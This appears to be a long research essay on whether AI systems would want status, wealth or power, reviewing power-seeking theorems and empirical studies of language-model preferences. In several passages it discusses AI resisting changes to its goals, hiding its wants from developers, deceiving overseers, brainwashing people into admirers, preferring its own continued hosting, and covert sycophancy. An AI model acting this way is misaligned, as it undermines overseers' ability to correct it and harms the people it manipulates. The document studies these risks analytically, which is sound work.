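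Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that doesn't enjoy discovery can still make discoveries whose value nobody could have predicted. A person might look into an odd patch of dirt out of idle curiosity and find buried treasure. The agent can notice that such investigations sometimes turn up something valuable, and adopt a policy of checking strange patches of dirt whenever this takes little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding a love of discovery to such an agent to giving a person a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get to places like the grocery store, and the drug wouldn't make them any better at buying groceries. It might even make them worse at it, if they kept opening and closing the door instead of going to the store.

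The agent would also have no reason to take the drug for the pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that if it changed to want happiness, it would be glad of the change. But it also predicts that the change would result in fewer cubes, so it declines.

The paper extends the argument to boredom and says it also holds for honor, filial responsibility and friendship. It doesn't discuss status, but the argument easily applies there too. An agent can work out who is watching, what would impress them and how useful their good opinion would be, and then seek only as much admiration as is worth the resources needed to get it.

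Suppose gilding a data center costs $5 million and would impress lenders enough to lower the interest they charge. An AI that considers only the financial return will buy the gold if it saves $8 million in interest, but not if it saves $4 million. An AI that also values the admiration itself at $2 million will buy it in both cases, because $4 million plus $2 million is more than $5 million. In the second case, it ends up $1 million poorer than the first AI. So an AI can benefit from status without wanting it, and wanting it can cost the AI money.

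This shows that a capable AI needn't want status for its own sake, though it still might. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a crude liking for admiration might score almost as well as careful calculation while being easier to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, saying that language models may come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But their argument about titanium cubes gives a reason to doubt that an AI would replace a want for status in the same way. An AI that already valued admiration for its own sake could foresee that losing the want would leave it with less admiration, which would be a reason to keep the want.

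### If developers built the reward in

Byrnes expects the most powerful AIs to be reinforcement learning agents that work more like brains than today's language models do. In his view such agents will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. (He says that language models already show some behavior typical of it, because they imitate people. If he is wrong about what kind of AI will be most powerful, that imitation matters much more.)

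Byrnes's earlier work was mostly about how human social drives work, but by 2026 he was asking whether programmers should build Approval Reward into AI systems. It might make an AI honest and respectful of other people's wishes. Sympathy Reward alone might lead an AI to maximize pleasure by, for example, strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip, and Approval Reward might counteract that. But Byrnes doesn't want to copy human social instincts wholesale, and he lists status-seeking among the parts that developers should probably leave out. Leaving it out could be hard, because on his own theory the same reward produces both the wish for prestige and the pride that keeps people honest.

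*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that Approval Reward makes people behave well mainly because they have similar amounts of power and can catch one another misbehaving. In the pessimist's view, a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into "adoring fans", then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can today.

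An AI in this position would have little use for a gold-plated data center, because gold is an expensive way to impress people and the AI could instead change what impresses them. So the most dangerous version of a want for status might involve no status goods.

The optimist replies that pride doesn't require a real audience. People can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and since a cartoon character doesn't exist, there is no point in brainwashing it. Byrnes says he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public when he is sure he is right, even if they think less of him for it. He concludes that he cares mainly about living up to his image of himself as honest and correct.

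The pessimist and the optimist disagree about whether pride would last if nobody could ever hold the AI to account. The pessimist points out that people do start behaving badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who the optimist thinks stayed fairly sane and humble despite having a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. One politician is weak evidence, and even he didn't have the kind of power the pessimist has in mind. Byrnes himself thinks this kind of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set things up in a particular way.

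Byrnes is doubtful about the obvious setup, in which the AI learns to want the approval of a particular person, say Hugh. Hugh approves of some honest answers and some misleading ones, and these cases have only his expressed approval in common. So the AI would probably learn to come across well to Hugh, which Byrnes thinks is also easier to learn than honesty. The AI would then have something like an ordinary human status drive and be willing to lie, cheat and steal to satisfy it.

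Byrnes would rather start by giving the AI a dislike of confusion, hoping it would come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them honestly, as Bob came to take pride in wine. This is his favorite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail. His predictions come from introspection and analogy with people, and no experiment has yet tested them on an AI with this kind of reward.

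### Do human ratings already reward approval?

An obvious objection is that today's language models may already have a specific social reward, which on this view could be all they need to want status. Developers train them on human approval by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Developers often also train a second model to predict the ratings, so that the first model can get a high score with nobody present. That looks a little like a person feeling proud before an imagined audience.

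The most important difference is what earns the reward. Raters score what the model wrote, whereas Approval Reward, as Byrnes describes it, responds to what a person is thinking. The thought of a friend's approval triggers it even before the person has done anything. Byrnes argues that rewarding behavior alone would produce a different desire. If you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed a robot following the rules, he expects it would learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and be quite willing to deceive you. Developers could get closer to Approval Reward by also scoring a model's written reasoning, but the model might then just learn to write reasoning that people like.

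The ratings also needn't teach the model anything about people. Approval Reward depends on whom you admire, but a model can earn high ratings by getting sums right without any notion of who is checking them. (Whether a reward based on ratings leaves a model wanting ever more is a separate question, which depends on how the scores work.)

Even so, the objection has some force, because ratings could still produce a want for approval.

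## The view that capable agents seek wealth and standing as means

An AI could want a lot of money and influence even if nothing in its training rewarded it for being admired, because both help with most other goals. On this view, the AI needs only some goals and enough intelligence to see what would help it reach them, not a special drive for money or influence.

The best-known version is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had called these "drives", but Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out a tax return,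 for example, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

Bostrom accepted that people pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and friends, but he thought an AI without social rivals would still not stop at a modest amount, such as enough computers to run its own mind. More computers would let the AI think faster and for longer, and more material would let it build backups and defenses. Even an AI that cared about only one planet could use the resources of other planets to protect it. If the AI could build space probes that copy themselves, it could get much of the universe by building just one.

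He also allowed that an AI may not find resources worth pursuing if it can't collect them easily, can't turn them into anything useful, or has competitors that got to them first.

### Why keeping options open suits most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. A small decision tree gives the idea. Suppose an AI has a construction budget and two choices today:

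- Spend the money on a gilded hall.
- Hold the money, and tomorrow buy one of three things:
  - more chips
  - a power plant
  - a laboratory

Suppose we know nothing about the AI's goals except that it ranks these four outcomes from best to worst. There are 24 possible rankings. The gilded hall comes first in 6 of them, and an outcome the AI can get only by holding the money comes first in the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, a patient AI holds the money three times out of four.

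The general proof starts with any goal that makes the gilded hall the best outcome and swaps the values of the hall and the chips, which produces a goal that makes holding the money best. So every goal that favors the smaller branch has a partner that favors the larger one, and the larger branch also has goals left over, such as those that put the laboratory first. Turner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one branch contains a copy of the other plus something extra, given some conditions on how the branches connect.

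They define an agent's power as, roughly, how well it could do from its current position, averaged across many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with only one outcome left gets 0.5 on average, an agent that can choose the better of two gets 0.67, and an agent that can choose the best of three gets 0.75. Gold plating reduces power in this sense because it uses up money that could have bought many other things.

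The tendency depends on how far ahead an agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next step has no reason to prefer the branch with more options after that. In the video game Pac-Man, getting caught by a ghost leaves the player with a single "game over" screen forever, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. For a far-sighted agent, avoiding the ghost is therefore the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

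Trained AIs rarely choose perfectly, but the proofs cover agents that do, in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents accumulate resources, but don't prove it.

### What random goals favor

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent AI, Sia, if we drew her desires at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a value that is independent of the other values. We then can't predict which of two options Sia would prefer in a single choice. For example, she is as likely to prefer building a power plant as dancing the Macarena.

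Three tendencies do appear when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. First, she is more likely to do things that leave less to chance. A gamble mixes good and bad outcomes, so its value to her tends to be middling, while a sure thing has a better chance of being the best option (and of being the worst). Second, she often tends to keep her current desires. Third, she tends to make choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for one of four other prizes on later days. Today's prize is her favorite only one time in five, so she usually waits.

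That agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, technology or even safety. Having more choices isn't the same as having any of these. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. If her desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to pull the trigger, because more of the possible plans start that way.

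He also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. An AI that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to make a fortune first.

With Gallow's random desires, Sia might love one future and hate another that differs from it by a single grain of sand. An AI trained to cure a disease, by contrast, would probably like most futures without the disease, and money could help bring about many of them. So the fact that random desires don't tend to favor gaining resources isn't much evidence about trained desires. The milk example is more of a problem for the view because it involves an ordinary goal. Acquiring resources makes sense only when the goal is large and distant enough to justify the effort.

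### Theorems and their limits

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so hard that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems don't adequately support the last claim.

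He has several reasons. Some theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, and further argument is needed to show that agents would seek power over people. The models treat AIs as clever enough to defeat humanity but represent their thinking with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of how people think. Many of the models leave out moral understanding and motivation. Some of the dangers they describe may have easy technical fixes. The models also include almost no assumptions about the people who design AIs.

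An oversized data center matters much less than the end of human control, so some of these objections are weak here. An AI could buy far more computers than it needs without robbing anyone. The objection about designers still applies, because developers choose rewards for a purpose, and a count of all possible goals is poor evidence of the ones their AIs will end up with. Which goals they end up with also depends on how many different goals fit the same training.

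Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, with a wider range of probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that lets it do everything the alternative does and more, and almost certain to choose one that expands its abilities in every direction. More money, energy or computing power might come close to doing that.

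But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. When there are four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows how well two agents would do if an outcome is worth 1 to an agent that likes it and 0 otherwise.

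| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Likes only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

We can't say which position an agent will seek without knowing how easy it is to please. An easily pleased agent, which dislikes only one thing, wants protection from that thing, whereas an agent that likes only one thing is hard to please and wants the best chance of getting it.

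Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would let them get almost anything they might want. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

This makes it hard to use the thesis to predict that an AI would want status. An AI on the verge of absolute power would want computers, but it would have little use for standing, because nobody's opinion could help or hurt it much. Standing is useful in a world with many rivals, where the thesis predicts least.

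When agents have rivals, however, wanting influence as a means can lead them to compete for it even if none of them cares about being ahead. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, who each have complete power over the toppings because the others would go along with any suggestion. Once they want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power comes at the expense of another's.

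### Status as a stand-in for influence

If standing is useful because it brings influence, perhaps people learn to want it for that reason. Byrnes debated this with Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). Cannell thinks the desire for status isn't innate, and that children learn it very early as a "proxy" for what he calls empowerment (roughly, having lots of options in the future).

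According to Cannell, a baby's brain has a general learning process that seeks control over whatever strongly affects the baby's situation. This includes the position of its arms and legs, which it can't control at first, and what its parents believe and want, since they decide nearly everything that happens to it. The same process that teaches the baby to move its arms therefore teaches it to influence what other people think.

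Byrnes replies that infants can't realistically work out which actions will leave them with more options. Even adults often gain influence without understanding how. For example, people learn not to mess with someone quick to anger, but that person gets angry because of their temperament and may never notice the advantage. Byrnes thinks evolution supplied many cruder drives, such as a fear of heights, that together approximate a desire for empowerment. He agrees that status tends to bring influence and that this helps explain why people evolved to want status, but he thinks this explains almost nothing about how the brain produces that want. He calls the idea that people only learn to seek status "a hypothesis worth entertaining", but he strongly believes it is wrong.

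He does accept this kind of explanation for money. He likes having it because he has used it to get other things he likes, not because of any innate drive.

Neither of them describes an experiment that would settle the matter. Byrnes's Tom Hanks example doesn't settle it either, because famous people usually have influence, and a learned proxy could easily produce the same preference.

Who is right about babies may not matter much for AI. If a general reward for control *can* produce status-seeking, developers who give an AI such a reward and train it among people or other AIs might get a status-seeker without ever rewarding approval. This would be a middle position between Byrnes's view and Bostrom's, because the AI would have a special drive, but for control rather than admiration.

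### When gilding pays

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi independently explained how waste can carry information. Spence showed that a degree could reveal a worker's ability even if the worker learned nothing useful, provided that able people found it easier to get one. Zahavi argued that a peacock's enormous tail is good evidence of health because a sickly bird couldn't survive with it.

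The same reasoning could apply to a gilded data center. Suppose investors can't see how rich an AI is, and being thought rich is worth 5 units to it. Gilding costs a rich AI 1 unit and a poor AI 10, measured by what else each could have done with the money. A rich AI therefore gains 4 by gilding, while a poor one would lose 5. So only rich AIs gild, and investors are right to treat the gold as evidence of wealth.

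The signal works only because gilding is a bigger sacrifice for a poor AI than for a rich one. If every AI lost 1 unit of value by gilding, they would all do it and investors would learn nothing from the gold. The sacrifices usually differ because the poor AI has to give up chips it badly needs, while the rich one gives up something it will hardly miss. If the value of money to an AI follows the logarithm of its wealth, an AI with $100 million loses about 0.05 units of value by spending $5 million, and an AI with $10 million loses about 0.69. If an extra dollar is worth the same to an AI however rich it is, both lose the same amount, and the signal fails unless the poor AI can't raise the money.

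An AI that uses gold only as a signal also has reason to buy as little as possible. If the cost is proportional to the amount of gold, half as much would cost the rich AI 0.5 and the poor AI 5, which is all the poor AI stands to gain. The rich AI should therefore buy slightly more than half. If poor AIs later get rich enough that even the full amount costs them only 3, they will start buying gold too, and the rich AIs will have to buy more.

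This signaling could look just like an insatiable wish to outdo rivals, but it has a limit. An AI that signals only as a means would not spend more than 5 units of resources on a reputation worth 5, whereas one that wanted the grandest building for its own sake might spend much more.

AIs may also have better ways to prove their wealth. An AI could let an auditor check its accounts, or prove how much computing power it has by solving in an hour a problem that would take a smaller data center a week. If the proof costs 0.1, the AI ends up 4.9 better off, compared with 4 if it buys the gold. Inspecting an AI's code might also reveal its intentions, which people find very hard to prove to each other. Bostrom suggests that an AI could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal. Partners who could check this wouldn't need to guess at the AI's character from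 its displays of wealth.

These alternatives have problems of their own. An inspection can reveal secrets. Inspectors also have to be sure that the code they are shown is the code that is running, and even then the weights of a neural network are hard to interpret. The AI could have rented the computing power briefly. Some of the audience may also be people, who might find a golden lobby more convincing than a set of accounts.

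So gilding makes most sense where direct checks are impossible or the people who matter don't trust them. Even there it could backfire. Gallow notes that visibly having more than others can cause resentment, so an AI that needs people's permission to keep operating might do better with a plain building.

### Whether a means can become an end

If investors start relying on audits instead, an AI that bought gold only to impress them will stop buying it, but it will still have a use for its computers. This view therefore gives much more reason to expect large data centers than gilded ones.

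Wants don't always stay instrumental, though. Suppose an AI faces 100 training tasks in which it can try to impress a reviewer. Trying earns a point in 98 of them and loses a point in the other 2, so an AI that always tries scores 96. Another AI first works out whether trying would help. It avoids both losses, but the extra thinking reduces its score by 0.03 points per task, so it scores 98 − 3 = 95. Training would then slightly favor the AI that always tries to impress. If trying helped in only 80 of the tasks, the scores would be 60 and 77, and training would clearly favor the AI that checks first.

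The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a means is most likely to become an end when it almost always helps in training and checking whether it will help takes a lot of work. A very capable AI might be able to check so easily that the shortcut has no advantage. Training might also produce only a habit, which the AI would give up as soon as it noticed the habit interfering with its other goals. That would not be a terminal want, because the AI wouldn't sacrifice anything else for it.

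An agent might also take on a new terminal want deliberately. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, even though they don't particularly like children now. An AI might do so to get more of what it already wants. Suppose lenders prefer borrowers who truly care about their reputation, because such borrowers repay even when they could get away with defaulting. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes might then get more cubes by coming to care about its reputation, provided the lenders could verify the change. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's example refused to change its wants because the change would have meant fewer cubes, a reason that wouldn't apply here.

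Once an AI has a terminal want, it may well keep it. In Gallow's simplest example, Sia can keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or change her desires and get a third prize that she can already predict. If all three are equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three, because the better of two prizes usually beats the third. Bostrom notes that an agent may instead delete part of its goals if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. A taste for gold that the agent can almost never indulge might be a good candidate.

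Even if AI systems come to value means as ends, gold is unlikely to be one of them. Training would have to reward it repeatedly, as it might if reviewers preferred attractive buildings. Money, computing power and good reviews are useful in far more tasks, so an AI is more likely to hoard chips it has no use for, whether or not anyone sees them.

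## The view that language models take such wants from human writing

Human writing might give an AI a reason to want gold in particular, while a reward for approval and the usefulness of wealth give it little reason to. People have written for thousands of years about admiring gold, hoarding it and covering ceilings with it, and language models learn to predict that writing before developers teach them anything else. On this view, a model could learn to want status goods from text in much the same way as it learns grammar.

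### How predicting text could teach a want

Suppose that in stories where a rich man's neighbor buys a bigger yacht, the man orders an even bigger one 80% of the time. A model that has learned nothing about envy might put the chance at 50%, while one that has learned about envy puts it at 80%. Pre-training penalizes each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, so the average penalty is 0.69 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. Training therefore favors the model that has learned about envy, even though nobody set out to teach it about envy.

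Language models learn a lot about how people relate to money. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six models predicted the life satisfaction of people with different incomes. All six correctly predicted that richer people would be more satisfied, but they somewhat overestimated how strong the link is in survey data.

Still, a model can predict what an envious man would do without being envious, and it also has to predict monks who give away everything they own. It could acquire a want only if something made it act like one sort of character most of the time, and post-training does roughly that. Developers reward the answers a helpful assistant would give, and the model fills in the rest of the assistant's personality from the people described in its training data.

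As a crude picture, imagine that pre-training leaves a model able to play 100 characters, 60 of whom care a lot about status. Post-training then keeps the ones who give helpful answers. If half of each group do, 30 status-seekers and 20 others remain, so 60% of the remaining characters still care about status. But if status-seekers tend to boast and raters dislike boasting, perhaps only 10 of the 60 remain, and the proportion falls to a third (10 out of 30). A real network doesn't contain a list of characters, but the picture shows how a trait can survive training that never rewards it, or become less common by accident.

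Language models could also pick up the human want for more. Rayo and Becker's forager needed feelings that reset, but a model playing someone who is never satisfied only has to keep predicting that person. After the character buys a bigger yacht, the model will probably predict that he notices an even bigger one. But human writing also includes warnings against greed, such as the story of King Midas, and a helpful assistant may have more in common with characters who learn that lesson.

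What people write about their wants can also differ from the wants themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models reported how they would feel about winning or losing money. Unlike people in the same kind of experiment, they reported stronger feelings about gains than about equal losses. This may be because post-training encourages cheerful language, or because positive words are more common than negative ones in human writing, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones do. Tests on models without post-training didn't settle which explanation is right.

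Human writing could understate or overstate how much people want status. People rarely admit in writing that they want it, but novelists and gossip columnists often write about other people's status-seeking.

### Wants that have nothing to do with serving people

Some people who often talk with language models think the models already want things for themselves. They report that models get excited about having robot bodies, gloomy about their coming retirement, and touched when someone builds them a long-term memory. These wants are sometimes called non-servitude preferences because they aren't about being useful to anyone.

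The argument for expecting such wants in models is that the people in the training text almost never live only to serve others. If models learned nearly all their habits of thought from these people, it would be surprising if they learned none of those people's other wants. Models might also have a reason to hide such wants, since a developer who noticed them might train them away.

A body, continued hosting and a lasting memory are not status goods, since a memory, for example, is just as useful to a model if every other model has one too. All three would help with a wide range of goals, so the instrumental view predicts these wants about as well as the human-writing view does. A wish for a better body than other models have would be much more informative, but these reports don't mention one.

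The reports are also weak evidence that the models want anything. When a user hopes to find a person in the model, the conversation is likely to read like one with a person. Some companies' models reportedly deny having any preferences, but this is no better evidence, because training can teach a model to deny wants as easily as to claim them.

Another objection to the argument is that developers have mostly tried to give models good values in general and haven't tried very hard to make them want only to serve. If so, the other wants that current models seem to have are little evidence of how hard such wants would be to prevent. One critic thinks models are already too obedient, since they will help a user fill the internet with junk to make a few dollars, and that the market rewards companies whose models do as they're told.

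The most important objection is about future AIs. Some critics, like Byrnes, doubt that the most powerful AIs will get most of their concepts by imitating people. Even if they start out that way, they will have to learn a great deal that no human knows, and their ways of thinking may change so much that human wants don't survive. This is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligent AI would share our taste for gold, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility for language models like today's.

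### Ranking a kayak against half a million dollars

Making models choose between outcomes is a more systematic way to find out what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. One was "You receive a kayak". Others included receiving $500,000, getting a furnished apartment in New York, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and becoming the chief technology officer of Google. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model with no preference may always answer "A".

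They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the apartment's average is 1 higher than the kayak's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the apartment 84% of the time.

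This worked better with more capable models. The largest models' preferences were circular (preferring the apartment to the kayak, the kayak to the horse and the horse to the apartment) less than 1% of the time. In two OpenAI models, the rankings also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos or placed them inside logs of software work.

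More capable models also ranked the outcomes more similarly. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If they are right, this similarity is some of the best available evidence that models get preferences from human writing. But companies also post-train their models in similar ways, which could have the same effect.

To look for power-seeking, the researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, separating coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds. They then checked how closely a model's utilities followed these scores. Models moderately favored non-coercive power, and this preference did not increase with capability. More capable models tended to favor coercive power less, and the larger models were generally strongly averse to it, although some capable models still favored it.

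More capable models like non-coercive power about as much as less capable ones do. If models liked power because they had worked out how useful it is, you'd expect the smarter ones to like it more, so the flat trend fits somewhat better with a taste picked up from human writing, in which most people would rather be rich than poor. More capable models also dislike coercion more, but that probably has more to do with post-training, since developers discourage violent answers and these models may learn this more thoroughly.

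None of this separates a desire for status from other explanations. A model that would rather be Google's chief technology officer than a fry cook might want the prestige, the salary or the influence, or it might just be giving the answer most people would give.

Another result is weak evidence of insatiability. When the researchers varied how much of something an outcome contained, utility often closely followed the logarithm of the amount, which has no ceiling. But they mostly varied human and animal lives and years of healthy life, not possessions, and they left out cases where the curve fit badly. A curve that fits well over the amounts tested may also be wrong for much larger ones.

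### When a preferred outcome doesn't motivate

Wanting something involves giving something up for it, but a model gives up nothing by answering "A". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer.

They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. As in the earlier research, the choices were very consistent, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had sometimes ranked high and sometimes low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the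 sponsor had promised.

The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to make sure that the judges could detect better work.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
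| Funds something harmful | Names no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't make them do so. Even an offer to save 1,000 lives had no detectable effect, while calling the model "world-class" improved its essays. You would expect this if the quality of a model's work depends mostly on which character it is playing, since a world-class essayist writes better essays than a merely skilled one whatever the reward.

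The lack of extra effort doesn't prove that the models had no preference. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they might have worked equally hard for any client, as a conscientious professional would. Also, none of the prizes was for the model itself. But the experiment does show that a neat ranking of outcomes is poor evidence of a motive, because a model that ranks the New York apartment above the kayak might not do anything to get either.

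Language models seem fairly consistent in the preferences they state, even when questions are put in different ways. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured attitudes to risk and found that models rarely contradicted themselves and behaved much like the rational agents in economics textbooks. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

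### What models choose to do

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then do them, which gave the choices slightly higher stakes. In one experiment, a model could do either a shorter or a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40, or writing 20 crossword clues or 40. Among jobs that required equally long answers, models usually avoided the longer version more when the work was tedious than when it was creative. The difference was larger in more capable models.

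Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone trained this preference on purpose, because computers don't get tired and companies would like to sell models that are happy to do boring work. The preference could well come from people, who often complain about tedious work. Another possibility is that training penalized mistakes. A longer list of temperature conversions would then carry more risk, since each one can be wrong in a way that a metaphor can't really be.

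They also gave each model free time to write 20 essays on any subject. An automatic reader described 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers then wrote questions that called for such essays and let models choose between those and real questions from Quora. These "leisure" questions ranked highest for nearly every model. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-ranked types of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the model would choose the highest-ranked type over the lowest about 97% of the time.

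If models had simply absorbed average human tastes, you would expect them to spend more of their free time on money, sport and other people. Some people write essays about stillness for pleasure, but not many. Perhaps post-training selects a thoughtful character, or perhaps this is just what people expect an AI to write about when it is free to choose.

When the models had web access and a computer, their tastes differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. None of this looks like status-seeking, but the models had nothing to buy, no rank to gain and only ten turns to act. Their choice of jobs isn't much more informative. They preferred scientific and technical work to real estate, retail and finance, but someone who finds real estate work dull may still want an expensive house.

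All 20 models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking wouldn't want to hear, which was the result closest to a concern for standing. The effect was 310 Elo points, so a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and suspect that training on human ratings causes it. That seems more likely than imitation, since many people in human writing enjoy telling unwelcome truths. But avoiding disapproval in a conversation is very different from wanting admiration, and even more different from wanting gold.

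According to Wang and colleagues, the preference tests in Anthropic's reports on its Claude models cover only whether tasks are helpful, harmful, difficult or urgent and how much agency they allow. In her introduction to an interview with Kyle Fish about Anthropic's first welfare assessment of a Claude model, Luisa Rodriguez says the model strongly avoided harmful tasks and preferred helpful ones. Anthropic trains Claude to behave that way, so it is hard to tell whether these choices show anything beyond the training.

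### Spending money on luxuries

Experiments on shopping are more relevant to the gold-plated data center. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a premium product and varied the reason for the purchase. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one made the models choose the premium product about three and a half times as often. Without any such cue they already tended to choose premium, and practical reasons made them choose it less often. People respond to similar cues, so the models may have learned from human writing when a luxury is appropriate. An AI could apply the same knowledge to a data center and decide against gold plating, because nearly every cue there is practical.

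Models that shop for other people may also spend too much. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user, 240 times. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and extras such as free wine in the minibar. If a harbor view raised a room's chance of being chosen as much as a HK$300 discount did, the model's implied willingness to pay for the view was HK$300.

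The three larger models that gave usable results were generally willing to pay more than human guests were in an earlier study. This could be because the money wasn't theirs, and inflation may explain some of the difference, since the human figures date from 2015. The models would pay more when told that the user was a business traveler whose company was paying and less when told that the user was a student on a budget, adjusting to the customer as a travel agent should.

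Several smaller models appeared to prefer a room *because* it cost more, but they also tended to pick whichever room came first, whatever it was like. Reusens and colleagues sensibly didn't treat the apparent preference as a real taste for status goods.

Cross and colleagues, whose simulated Angelenos bought more luxuries after going on dates, ran several further experiments that help to explain why. They first tested whether high prices made the luxuries attractive, by preventing sellers from raising them. If agents had wanted the goods because they were becoming more expensive, demand should have fallen. Instead, status goods rose from 35% of purchases to 48%. This suggests that the agents were copying what they had seen other people wear, and that rising prices had only made it harder to afford. (Even at the original prices a Rolex was still expensive, so the result doesn't show that cost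 is irrelevant.)

The researchers also gave the same model a new set of characters, from Kerala in India, and had both groups make everyday choices. The Keralans mostly took cow's milk in their coffee, while the Angelenos favored oat milk or none. The Keralans chose green for a social media banner more than 70% of the time, while the Angelenos' choices varied much more. The model presumably has no preference of its own about milk. It has learned what people in each place tend to like and chooses accordingly, and it may have learned about Rolex watches in the same way.

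### Competition between agents

A positional want should be easiest to detect when AIs compete. In one of Cross and colleagues' scenarios, agents could share a video expressing moral outrage, share a harmless one, such as a cake-decorating video, or do nothing. Sharing the outrage video could bring likes from friends who agreed, but the agent could lose friends who didn't. Agents who also went on dates, where their behavior might come up, shared it 42% of the time, compared with 29% for agents without a social life. They also more often chose a large public donation over a small anonymous one or none (35% against 26%).

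These agents at least acted as if they cared how a choice would look, but they weren't trying to outrank each other. They were also still playing human characters.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) looked more directly at whether models care about the gap between their own payoff and someone else's. It estimated each model's preferences both from standard one-off questions and from its play in strategic games. Models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the one-off questions than in the games. This could be because models profess the values their developers like, though a game also gives a model more to consider.

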